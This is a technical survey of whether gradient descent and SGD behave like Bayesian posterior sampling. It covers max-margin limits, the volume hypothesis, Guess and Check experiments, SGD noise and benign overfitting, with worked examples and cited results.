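The MAP estimate is the solution with the least L1 norm, which the diagonal linear network approaches when trained from a small initialisation. This estimate is far from the posterior average under the same prior. So an algorithm can minimise the norm corresponding to a prior without its predictions being Bayesian averages for that prior.

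Gradient descent and the posterior mean also disagree when the Gaussian prior has unequal variances. With prior variances of 4 and 1 for the two weights, the posterior mean is (2.5, 1.25), which predicts 3.75 at (2, −1). If the starting weights are drawn with those same variances, the solutions gradient descent reaches still average (1, 2), which predicts 0. Doubling the first feature before training restores the agreement, because the distance that gradient descent minimizes is then scaled the same way as the prior.

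In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) train a Gaussian distribution over weights instead of a single weight vector. They start it at the prior and minimise its expected loss, with no penalty for leaving the prior. For overparameterised linear regression, they prove that among the distributions that fit the data, gradient descent ends at the one nearest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move. With a standard normal prior, this distribution is exactly the zero-noise posterior. With unequal prior variances it generally isn't, because Bayesian conditioning and moving mass as little as possible give different means.

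The equivalence also fails when a model is nonlinear in its parameters. An example is the model a(bx₁ + x₂), with parameters a and b, trained on one example with input (1, 0) and label 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits, and the prediction at (0, 1) is a. Gradient flow on the squared loss keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting values determine which point on the curve ab = 1 it reaches. If both parameters start from standard normal values, the mean square of the resulting predictions at (0, 1) is about 1.30, compared with 1.43 under the zero-noise posterior. The two distributions are therefore different, though similar.

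Even a network wide enough to follow its linearisation need not yield exact draws. Training turns its initial function f₀ into

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where k(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This formula produces a posterior draw if the random function f₀ has a covariance proportional to k. That holds when only the last layer trains. When every layer trains, k also includes the gradients for the earlier layers, whereas the covariance of f₀ does not, so the result is not a draw from the posterior for either kernel.

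Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues avoid this mismatch in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025). They linearise a network around its trained parameters, start many copies of the linear model from Gaussian perturbations of those parameters, and train each copy. With the squared loss and linearly independent gradients at the training inputs, the trained copies are draws from a noise-free posterior for the linearised model. Their proof does not cover cross-entropy, the multiclass form of the logistic loss. On separable data that loss has no minimum at finite weights, so a starting point has no nearest solution.

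### Classification: two different limits

In logistic regression, the likelihood of a label is 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)), where z is again the input multiplied by its label. Its negative logarithm is the logistic loss. With a Gaussian prior of variance s² on each weight, the MAP estimate therefore minimises

L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²)

where L is the loss summed over the examples. A large s makes the penalty weak. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, prove that on separable data the direction of the minimiser tends to the max-margin direction as the penalty vanishes.

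The proof compares two unit-length separating directions u and v with margins mᵤ > mᵥ. At length t, the total loss in direction u is at most n·ℓ(tmᵤ), and the loss in direction v is at least ℓ(tmᵥ). For the exponential loss, ℓ(tmᵥ)/ℓ(tmᵤ) = exp(t(mᵤ − mᵥ)), which exceeds n once t is large enough, so u then has a lower loss than v for the same penalty. The MAP estimate grows without limit as s increases, so its direction must converge to the one with the largest margin. The same proof works for a Laplace prior, whose MAP direction tends to the L1 max-margin solution.

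The posterior as a whole has a different limit. If w = sv, then v has a standard normal prior, and each label has likelihood 1/(1 + exp(−s·v·z)). As s grows, this likelihood tends to 1 if v labels the example correctly and to 0 if it doesn't, so the posterior over directions tends to the prior restricted to the version space. With an equal-variance Gaussian prior, every separating direction is equally likely in this limit.

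In the two-point data set, with z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 2), the separating directions lie between 0 and 90 degrees. The MAP direction is at 52 degrees for s = 1, 34 for s = 10, 30 for s = 100 and 29 for s = 1,000. As s grows, it tends to 26.6 degrees, the same limit as gradient descent, while the posterior mean direction tends to 45 degrees. Every direction above 33.7 degrees labels the new point (−1, 1.5) positive. These directions make up 0.63 of the range, so in this limit the posterior average gives the point a probability of 0.63 of being positive.

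In the limit, gradient descent gives the label minus. Applying the logistic function to the scores from the earlier run gives plus a probability of 8% at t = 1,000,000 and 0.3% at t = 10¹², and this probability tends to zero. The same path points at exactly 45 degrees at t = 2, so a run stopped there would agree with the posterior vote on every new point.

The MAP estimate differs so much from the average because it is atypical of the posterior. For s = 1,000, it has length 13, while the median posterior draw has length 1,177. Only about one draw in 12,000 is as short as the MAP estimate. At typical lengths, nearly every separating direction gives both labels a likelihood close to 1, so the likelihood hardly distinguishes between these directions. The MAP estimate balances a small remaining loss against a small penalty, and at that point the exact shape of the loss matters.

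Changing the loss shows this dependence. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that gradient descent and the penalised minimiser converge to the same direction for any convex, strictly decreasing loss that never reaches its lower bound, if either one settles on a direction. With the 1/u loss from earlier, both converge to 38.4 degrees. If we turn such a loss into a likelihood, the posterior mean direction still tends to 45 degrees, because the limiting posterior depends only on which directions separate the data.

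Random starts recover the posterior in regression, but not here. By Soudry's theorem, every start leads to the same direction, so an ensemble of fully converged runs has no spread. Stopping early preserves some spread, but with the wrong distribution. Suppose the starts have a very large variance and each run stops when its logistic loss is small. A quarter of the starts already separate the two points and hardly move. Half get exactly one point wrong, and gradient descent moves most of these just across the boundary of the version space, where they cluster near 0 or 90 degrees. A posterior would give these starts no weight because they fail to fit the data.

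### Centre of mass and largest ball

Herbrich and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. They represent each linear classifier by its direction, a point on the unit sphere. Each training example defines a plane through the origin, and the classifiers that label the example correctly lie on one side of it. The version space is the region of the sphere on the correct side of every plane.

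If all the inputs have the same length, an example's score is proportional to the distance between the classifier and that example's plane. The max-margin classifier maximises the smallest score, so it is the point farthest from its nearest plane, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. The posterior mean instead points to the version space's centre of mass.

A small version space on an ordinary sphere is nearly flat, so a triangle in the plane can approximate one. In an isosceles triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 10, the max-margin classifier is the centre of the largest inscribed circle, 0.9 above the base, while the centre of mass is 3.3 above it. If a new input's plane crosses the triangle parallel to the base at a height of 2, the max-margin classifier lies below the crossing line but 64% of the area lies above it, so the posterior vote gives the opposite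 label.

The ball picture requires inputs of equal length, and Herbrich and colleagues warn that longer inputs otherwise have more influence on the max-margin solution. In the two-point example, the second input is twice as long as the first, and this difference accounts for the whole gap. Scaling both inputs to length one would move the max-margin direction to 45 degrees. In two dimensions, normalising the inputs always closes the gap, because the version space is an arc and both centres lie at its midpoint. In higher dimensions, the two centres generally differ even after normalisation, as in the triangle example.

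Herbrich and colleagues prove that no learning rule has a lower expected error than the posterior vote when the true classifier is drawn at random from the prior. For a particular true classifier, another rule can do better. In the two-point example, if new inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, a classifier's error is its angle from the truth divided by 180 degrees. Averaged over all truths between 0 and 90 degrees, the expected error is 12.5% for the posterior vote, 14.6% for the max-margin direction and 16.7% for a single posterior draw. But if the truth is at 25 degrees, the max-margin direction is much more accurate than the posterior vote.

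The vote over a version space is generally not a linear classifier. Herbrich and colleagues define the Bayes point as the single classifier in the class that best approximates the vote on average. They show that, for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions, the centre of mass approaches the Bayes point as the posterior narrows. They estimate the centre of mass by simulating a billiard ball that bounces inside the version space and averaging its positions.

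For larger data sets, the paper uses the perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights after each mistake and stops once it classifies every example correctly. Shuffling the examples gives different solutions. In a test with 188 handwritten digits, the errors of 1,000 such solutions were distributed much like those of 1,000 posterior samples. Shuffling the data can therefore give something close to a posterior sample, at least for an algorithm that stops as soon as it fits the data. Across the paper's benchmarks, the estimated centre of mass consistently predicted better than the max-margin classifier when both had to fit the training set exactly.

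### The cost in accuracy when the class contains the truth

*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of this advantage for one standard model. A "teacher" vector w* is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the labels are the signs of w*·x. The learner is also a linear classifier and sees n examples, where n and d go to infinity with a fixed ratio α = n/d. For large α, the error on new data is about 0.4417/α for the posterior average and 0.500/α for the max-margin classifier.

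The max-margin error is thus about 13% higher and falls at the same rate. The constant for a single posterior draw follows from the posterior formula. Let q be the cosine of the angle between two independent posterior draws. In this setting the teacher is statistically equivalent to another draw, as *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* points out for equal teacher and learner noise levels. A draw therefore makes an angle of arccos(q) with the teacher, and its error is arccos(q)/π. The posterior average has error arccos(√q)/π, a special case of a formula in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026).

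When q is close to 1, arccos(q) is about √(2(1 − q)) and arccos(√q) is about √(1 − q). A draw's error, about 0.625/α, is therefore √2 times the error of the average. The teacher and the draw lie at the same small distance from the centre, in directions that are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is √2 times that distance.

| Rule | Error for large α | Error at α = 100 | Extra data to match the posterior average |
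|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.4417/α | 0.44% | none |
| Max-margin classifier | 0.500/α | 0.50% | 13% |
| Single posterior draw | 0.625/α | 0.62% | 41% |

By the same geometry, the max-margin classifier's distance from the centre of mass is √(0.500² − 0.4417²), or 0.234 in these units, compared with 0.4417 for a typical posterior draw. Averaging the weight vectors of m draws gives an error of 0.4417√(1 + 1/m)/α, which is lower than the max-margin classifier's error only when m is at least four. In this model, then, fully converged gradient descent predicts more like the posterior average than like a single posterior draw.

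The large margin doesn't by itself guarantee this accuracy. Aubin and colleagues found that a standard margin-based error bound grows in proportion to √α, while the actual error shrinks like 1/α. The accuracy also depends on the loss. When linear regression is fitted to the same ±1 labels with an L2 penalty of any strength, its error falls only in proportion to 1/√α. Even with the best penalty, the error is about 2.4% at α = 100, more than five times that of the posterior average.

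Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression with a well-chosen L2 penalty had an error within about 0.00001 of the posterior average's. This solution is the MAP estimate for a Gaussian prior whose variance is tuned for accuracy. Aubin and colleagues also construct a loss and a penalty from the known distributions of the teacher and the labels, and prove that the single solution minimising their sum has the same error as the posterior average in this model's high-dimensional limit. Constructing that loss requires the same knowledge of how the data arose as the Bayesian calculation does.

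## Do trained networks resemble posterior draws?

In the linear teacher model, a single posterior draw makes about 25% more errors than the max-margin classifier that gradient descent converges to. Nobody has a formula for this gap in deep networks, so researchers have mostly measured it in experiments. These experiments also bear on why overparameterised networks predict well.

One explanation for why trained networks predict well on new data is that most parameter settings that fit the training data predict badly, but gradient descent finds the rare good ones. The other explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that settings that predict well take up most of the parameter volume that fits the data, so almost any way of finding a fit would give a good network. "Volume" here usually means probability under the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn.

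### What Guess and Check can test

Guess and Check draws random parameters until a setting fits the training data. That setting is one draw from the zero-noise posterior. If the volume hypothesis is right, networks found this way should predict new cases about as well as trained ones. They should do much worse, perhaps no better than chance, if good predictions depend on how gradient descent chooses among the networks that fit.

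Guessing might work for a simple reason, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces to two papers from 2024. Suppose a random guess computes the true function with probability p. The true function fits every clean label, so Guess and Check needs at most 1/p guesses on average. A guess with an error rate above ε on new cases fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The chance of accepting such a guess is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. With p = 10⁻¹⁰ and 1,000 examples, the accepted network has less than a 1% chance of an error rate above 2.8%.

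This bound depends on how much prior probability the architecture gives to the true function, not on the number of parameters. Random networks tend to compute simple functions. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation.

Guess and Check becomes impractical as the training set grows because it needs too many guesses. Coin flips would match 16 binary labels about once in 65,000 tries and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. Direct tests have therefore used very small training sets, and larger experiments have had to estimate the posterior without guessing.

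### How often does SGD find each function?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared probabilities of functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated each of the about 10³⁰ possible lists of labels as a separate function. For each experiment they trained between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks from random starts, normally stopping each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

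To estimate the posterior, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a randomly initialised network approaches as its width grows. With the squared loss, this gives an explicit posterior. They drew a million samples from it and took the sign of each output as the label.

The two sets of frequencies were close, typically agreeing to within a factor of ten for the most common functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of SGD runs and 99.96% of posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture's prior is the main reason for good generalisation and that the optimiser is responsible for smaller differences.

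The agreement is less surprising than it might seem given 10³⁰ possible functions. Only about four million of them make four errors or fewer, so accuracy alone rules out nearly all the rest. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent. A function's probability is then roughly the product of one probability per image, so two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will give similar probabilities to whole functions.

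Their posterior also differs from the one Guess and Check samples. It treats the labels −1 and +1 as regression targets, so it favours functions whose training outputs are near those values, whereas Guess and Check accepts any function whose outputs have the right signs. For the cross-entropy loss, they used a likelihood that depends only on the signs, but this required a further approximation, and the match was looser.

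Stopping at the first perfect fit could make SGD look more Bayesian, as with the perceptron solutions that resembled posterior samples. But the correlation persisted when training with Adagrad, another optimiser, continued for 64 epochs after reaching a perfect fit.

The linearised network describes gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and tiny steps. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs produced a function that also appeared in samples from this model. On this measure, SGD was closer to the Bayesian approximation than to the linearised theory of its own training. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the tiny steps caused the mismatch but had no firm explanation.

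Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *On the Implicit Biases of Architecture and Gradient Descent*, found some support for each explanation. They bounded and estimated the average test error of the same kind of Gaussian-process posterior, which was better than chance, so typical functions that fit the data already generalise fairly well. But gradient descent can select functions with a much larger margin than is typical under the posterior, and these did substantially better. The best predictors can therefore be among the least probable functions under the posterior.

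### Guess and Check with actual networks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran Guess and Check itself in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, which gave the volume hypothesis its name. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images given between 2 and 32 training images. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network could fit the training images while mislabelling all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good test accuracy.

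Guess and Check reached about the same test accuracy as SGD in these experiments, and wider networks did better. But Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. In slides for a talk on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. A low loss at a fixed weight size means a large margin, so matching on loss removes one of the main advantages gradient descent might have.

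Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free search methods on larger training sets, and again found accuracy similar to SGD's. They note that these methods improve a solution step by step, so the results provide little evidence about volume.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and identified two confounds. The first was the size of the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are already tiny once SGD fits the training set, and training nearly stops while the margin is still small. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its predicted labels.

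Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with Guess and Check, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same. They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. Nearly all of these networks improved, although they already had no training errors.

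The second confound was how the loss was rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. That product is a loose upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input, and its looseness varies with width. When Peleg and Hein used a more direct estimate of this maximum rate of change, the accuracy of guessed networks at a given loss fell with width instead of rising. They therefore based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

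On that measure, widening the network helped SGD but barely changed Guess and Check or the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers made guessed networks worse, and trained networks either got worse or did not improve. These patterns appeared in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with at most 32 training examples. At this scale, the evidence is strong that SGD does more than take a typical draw. Depth may not hurt with more data, since deep networks are known to do well on large training sets.

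### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that Guess and Check's predictions for matrix factorisation fall to chance as the factors become wider, but become perfect as the number of factors grows. These results bear on whether the preference for low rank comes from gradient descent, a question that Razin and Cohen's work left open.

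A 2 × 2 matrix shows why width and depth differ. Suppose every entry of the true matrix is 1, so its rank is one, and the top-left entry is hidden. The model is a product of two factors of width k, with independent Gaussian weights scaled so that each entry of the product has variance 1. Each entry is a sum of k random terms, so when k is large, the four entries are almost independent normal variables, and the three visible ones give almost no information about the fourth. Among draws that fit the visible entries, the hidden entry has a mean of about 1/k and a standard deviation of about 1. At width 100, the mean is about 0.01, while the true value is 1.

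Depth changes the prior in the other direction. In a product of independent 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, each additional factor typically doubles the ratio between the two singular values. After 20 factors the ratio is around a million, so nearly all the prior probability lies close to matrices of rank one, and the three visible entries almost determine the fourth.

For wide two-layer factorisations, gradient descent from small weights selects unusual solutions, while for very deep ones a random fit also has low rank. The theorems hold only under narrow conditions. They assume that the true matrix has rank one, which depth favours. Guess and Check accepts any weights whose loss is below a fixed threshold, and the width and depth theorems use different priors.

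A wide network's posterior can generalise well on one problem and not at all on another, because under a wide prior a label affects the prediction for another input only if the kernel treats the two inputs as similar. This explains the apparent conflict between the result for wide factorisations and that of Mingard and colleagues, whose very wide model predicted digits well. Images of the same digit overlap a great deal, but the kernel of a wide factorisation treats different matrix entries as unrelated.

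### Estimating the volume for larger training sets

To avoid guessing, two groups have used versions of the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for measuring very rare states. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, and they aimed to estimate how many of these have each combination of training and test accuracy.

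The algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination, and accepts a move to a more common one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination. Eventually the algorithm spends about equal time on every combination, and the estimates give the relative counts. The longest run took 27 days.

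Pakman and colleagues trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. The table gives test accuracy for their base model, which has about 76,000 weights. The "random" column is the test accuracy at which the estimated number of networks that fit the training images perfectly is highest. The counts fall so steeply on either side that a network drawn at random from those that fit would almost certainly have close to this accuracy. The last column is the random network's error rate divided by that of full-batch gradient descent.

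| Data set | Training images | Random (%) | Full-batch gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 1.4 |

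On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. A deeper model and a wider one also had smaller gaps at 600 images than at 30 on both data sets, though the deeper model's gap on MNIST widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that typical solutions catch up as the data grow.

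Percentage points exaggerate how much random networks catch up with trained ones, because both accuracies are rising towards 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew on MNIST between 30 and 600 images and shrank on Fashion-MNIST, in all three models. A random network that fits 600 MNIST images still does worse than one trained on 300. The experiment gives good evidence that random networks improve quickly with data, but it is harder to tell from three training-set sizes whether they ever match trained ones.

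Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found more support for the volume hypothesis. They adapted the algorithm to real-valued weights by treating the network as a collection of moving atoms, with the loss as their energy. At each level of training loss, they compared the most common kind of network with networks trained by SGD to the same loss. The common networks predicted as well as the SGD-trained ones or better on spirals of coloured points, house prices, MNIST digits and a property of polymers. The result was similar for a ten-layer ResNet with 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images.

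Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the size of the training sets, but that can't be the whole explanation. The MNIST experiment by Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, and at 300 images Pakman and colleagues still found trained networks ahead by 6 to 17 points.

Network size is a likelier cause. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had only 362 parameters for those 250 images, so the data left an optimiser far less freedom. When they increased the width from 30 to 1,000 units in a separate regression task, the advantage of the common networks shrank and then disappeared. Their comparison also holds the training loss equal, which raises the same concern as Chiang and colleagues' loss matching. A random network with a very low loss may have a larger margin than one that only gets the labels right.

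Nobody can count solutions this way for language models, so *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the volume of parameter space around one trained network. It measures how far the parameters can move in each of many random directions before the network's outputs change noticeably, then combines the distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random initialisation lands in this region is one in 10^360,000,000.

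Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. One had an extra term in its loss that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the one trained with the extra term generalised badly and had the smaller estimated volume. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the result is only weak support because bad solutions could be individually small but very numerous. Scherlis and Belrose also say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Estimates that use simple random directions are almost always far too low.

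They think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume. Under this hypothesis, the distribution within the region can still be quite different from the posterior.

### Can gradient noise turn SGD into a sampler?

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) makes a separate argument for a Bayesian reading of SGD, based on the noise from mini-batches. When different examples pull the parameters in different directions, SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around a minimum instead of settling there. Its positions over time might have the same distribution as the posterior.

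Measure θ from the minimum and let H be the curvature matrix there, so that the average loss is about ½θᵀHθ plus a constant. Let C be the covariance of the noise in the gradient. For a small step size η, the positions approach a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

If the loss is a negative log-likelihood averaged over n examples and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n. The stationary covariance of SGD matches this if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, C = cI, and the step size is 2/(nc). Larger batches reduce c, so the step size must grow in proportion to the batch size. Smith and Le used a similar analysis in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) to predict how the best batch size changes with the step size and the amount of data.

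In real networks, as Scherlis and Belrose note, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Suppose the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature, so that C = cH. The equation then gives Σ = (ηc/2)I, an equal spread in every direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the posterior is ten times as wide in the flatter direction, while SGD's distribution is equally wide in both. Changing the step size changes the width of SGD's distribution but not its shape. Mandt and colleagues could correct the shape by rescaling the gradient with a suitable matrix, but ordinary SGD doesn't do this.

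When a model fits every label exactly under the squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD's noise disappears (C is zero) and SGD stops. In linear regression, SGD's noise also lies in the row space of the data, so it can't produce the spread of the zero-noise posterior, which is orthogonal to that space. In sample-then-optimise, that spread comes from the random starting weights.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds artificial noise of the right strength in every direction, and in principle it samples the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks. The noise argument therefore works best for constant-step training near a minimum that the data determine well. An overparameterised network fitted to zero loss is nearly the opposite case.

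### One draw or a vote

Guess and Check tests whether a trained network resembles a single posterior draw. A Bayesian prediction averages over many draws, and can be much more accurate than a prediction from one. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, compare individual networks. Gradient descent does better in their experiments, but this doesn't show that it would beat a vote among the guessed networks.

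There is some reason to expect a closer contest. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, model a wide network as a Gaussian process whose outputs on the training examples are exactly +γ or −γ. A larger γ corresponds to a larger margin. By the regression formula for the posterior, the output at a new input is

f(x) ~ N(γm(x), s²(x))

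where m(x) is the prediction of the minimum-norm interpolator for labels of ±1 and the variance s²(x), as before, doesn't depend on the size of the labels. The average of M independent draws has the same mean and a variance of s²(x)/M, so its signs have exactly the same distribution as those of one draw with a margin √M times as large.

For example, take a new input whose correct label is plus, with m = 0.5 and s = 1. One draw with γ = 1 labels it correctly 69% of the time. Averaging 16 draws raises this to 98%, and so does a single draw with γ = 4. In the limit of large γ, a single draw gives the same labels as the full posterior average.

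Farhang and colleagues confirmed the predicted benefit of averaging in ensembles of trained networks with small margins. Bernstein's thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), reports the same pattern in networks 2,048 units wide, where one function with a large margin performed about as well as an average of many with small margins. The model gives no exact prediction for networks found by Guess and Check, because it fixes the size of the training outputs and Guess and Check fixes only their signs. Farhang and colleagues also found that margin alone doesn't fully explain generalisation.

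This could reconcile the experiments. A well-trained network can be an unusual posterior draw, with a far larger margin and better accuracy than most, and still give labels close to those of the posterior average. The max-margin classifier behaved this way in the linear teacher model. A direct test would be to have a few thousand guessed networks vote on each test image, then compare the accuracy of the vote with SGD's 96.3%.

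Such a test would still use small networks and mostly clean labels, like nearly all the experiments so far. The theory also depends on clean labels, because the bound for Guess and Check assumes that the true function fits every training example. A single wrong label breaks this assumption, and Guess and Check then accepts only networks that reproduce the mistake.

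## What gradient descent predicts when no fitting solution is correct

When a model fits a wrong label, the harm to its predictions at other inputs depends on which fitting solution training reaches. For linear models, researchers can use the minimum-norm and max-margin theorems to identify that solution and calculate its error on new data.

### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their expected error on new data as the number of noisy examples goes to infinity:

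- In benign overfitting, the error converges to the lowest that any predictor could have.
- In tempered overfitting, the error converges to a higher value, which is finite and, in classification, still better than random guessing.
- In catastrophic overfitting, the error grows without limit or, in classification, rises to the level of random guessing.

The standard is the best predictor of any kind, so a method that finds the best predictor in its class still counts as tempered if the truth lies outside that class.

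Copying the label of the nearest training example is a case of tempered overfitting. If the label noise has variance σ², the squared error ends up σ² above the minimum, because each copied label includes its own noise.

The amount of noise that a model memorises can't explain why some interpolating classifiers make more errors than others. Nikolaou (2026) proves in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that they all store the same amount of label noise, which equals the number of training examples times the uncertainty that remains about a label once the input is known. In the paper's main example, with 4,096 examples and about 15% of labels flipped, this comes to roughly 2,400 bits. Yet the error rate above the unavoidable 15% was 0.5 percentage points for a random forest, 12.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 13.1 for a single decision tree. The methods that do badly are those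 whose prediction at a new input changes a lot from one training sample to another.

Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in neural networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels. When the networks fitted every label, their error on new pictures rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove it. On a task with two digits from photographs of house numbers, stopping training early brought the error close to zero despite the flipped labels. None of these data sets was large.

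### Hiding noise in weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator is benign. They assume that the average label is a linear function of the input. The answer then depends mainly on the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their principal directions. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after the first k:

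rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both quantities equal the number of remaining directions. Let k be the smallest number for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ)

to the expected squared error. For benign overfitting, both terms must go to zero. The signal must also survive, which requires r₀, the total variance divided by the largest, to be small compared with n.

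Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong features with variance 1 and a million weak features with variance 0.00001. Each example's weak features form a vector of squared length about 10, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other. The weak weights can therefore correct the fit to one example with almost no effect on the others. Correcting an error e this way adds e²/10 to the squared norm, so the minimum-norm interpolator chooses the strong weights v that minimise

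‖v‖² + (e₁² + … + eₙ²)/10

where eᵢ is the error that the strong features alone would make on example i. This is ridge regression on ten features, with a penalty so small that the result is close to ordinary least squares. Noise in the ten strong weights adds about 10/1,000 of σ² to the error on new data.

The weak weights fit everything else, which gives them a squared norm of about 100σ². On a new input, they multiply features of variance 0.00001, so they add only 0.001σ². The total of 0.011σ² agrees with the formula. The model fits all the noise, but mostly in directions that hardly affect new predictions.

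Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting requires far more low-variance directions than examples. It is rare when the dimension is infinite and the variances stay fixed as the number of examples n grows, because the variances must then shrink from one direction to the next only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. It is much more common when the dimension grows faster than n. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends such results to interpolators that minimise other norms, including every Lp norm with p above 1.

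Kernel regression shows all three kinds of overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues use approximate formulas from statistical physics, in which the kernel's eigenvalues take the place of the variances. If the k-th eigenvalue falls like 1/k^a with a > 1, the expected squared error on new noisy labels tends to aσ², of which σ² is unavoidable. For the linearisation of a wide ReLU network with inputs on a d-dimensional surface, a = 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance when d = 10. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, and exact fitting is catastrophic. In the same analysis, a fixed ridge penalty makes all these kernels benign.

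### When predicting zero is better

If every direction has the same variance, there are no low-variance directions in which the model can fit noise with little effect on its predictions. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates the error of the minimum-norm interpolator in this case. It also covers learners that are given only some of the features that determine the label. When the missing features are independent of the available ones, they act as noise, even if the full set of features determines the label exactly.

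Let γ be the number of visible features per example. Let b² be the squared norm of their true weights and s² the variance of the part of the label that they can't predict. The best linear predictor on the visible features has an error of s². For γ > 1 and large data sets, the minimum-norm interpolator exceeds that by

b²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1)

The first term is the signal that the fitted weights miss because they lie in the row space, which covers only a fraction 1/γ of the dimensions. The second term is the error from fitting noise, and it shrinks as γ grows because the noise is spread over more features.

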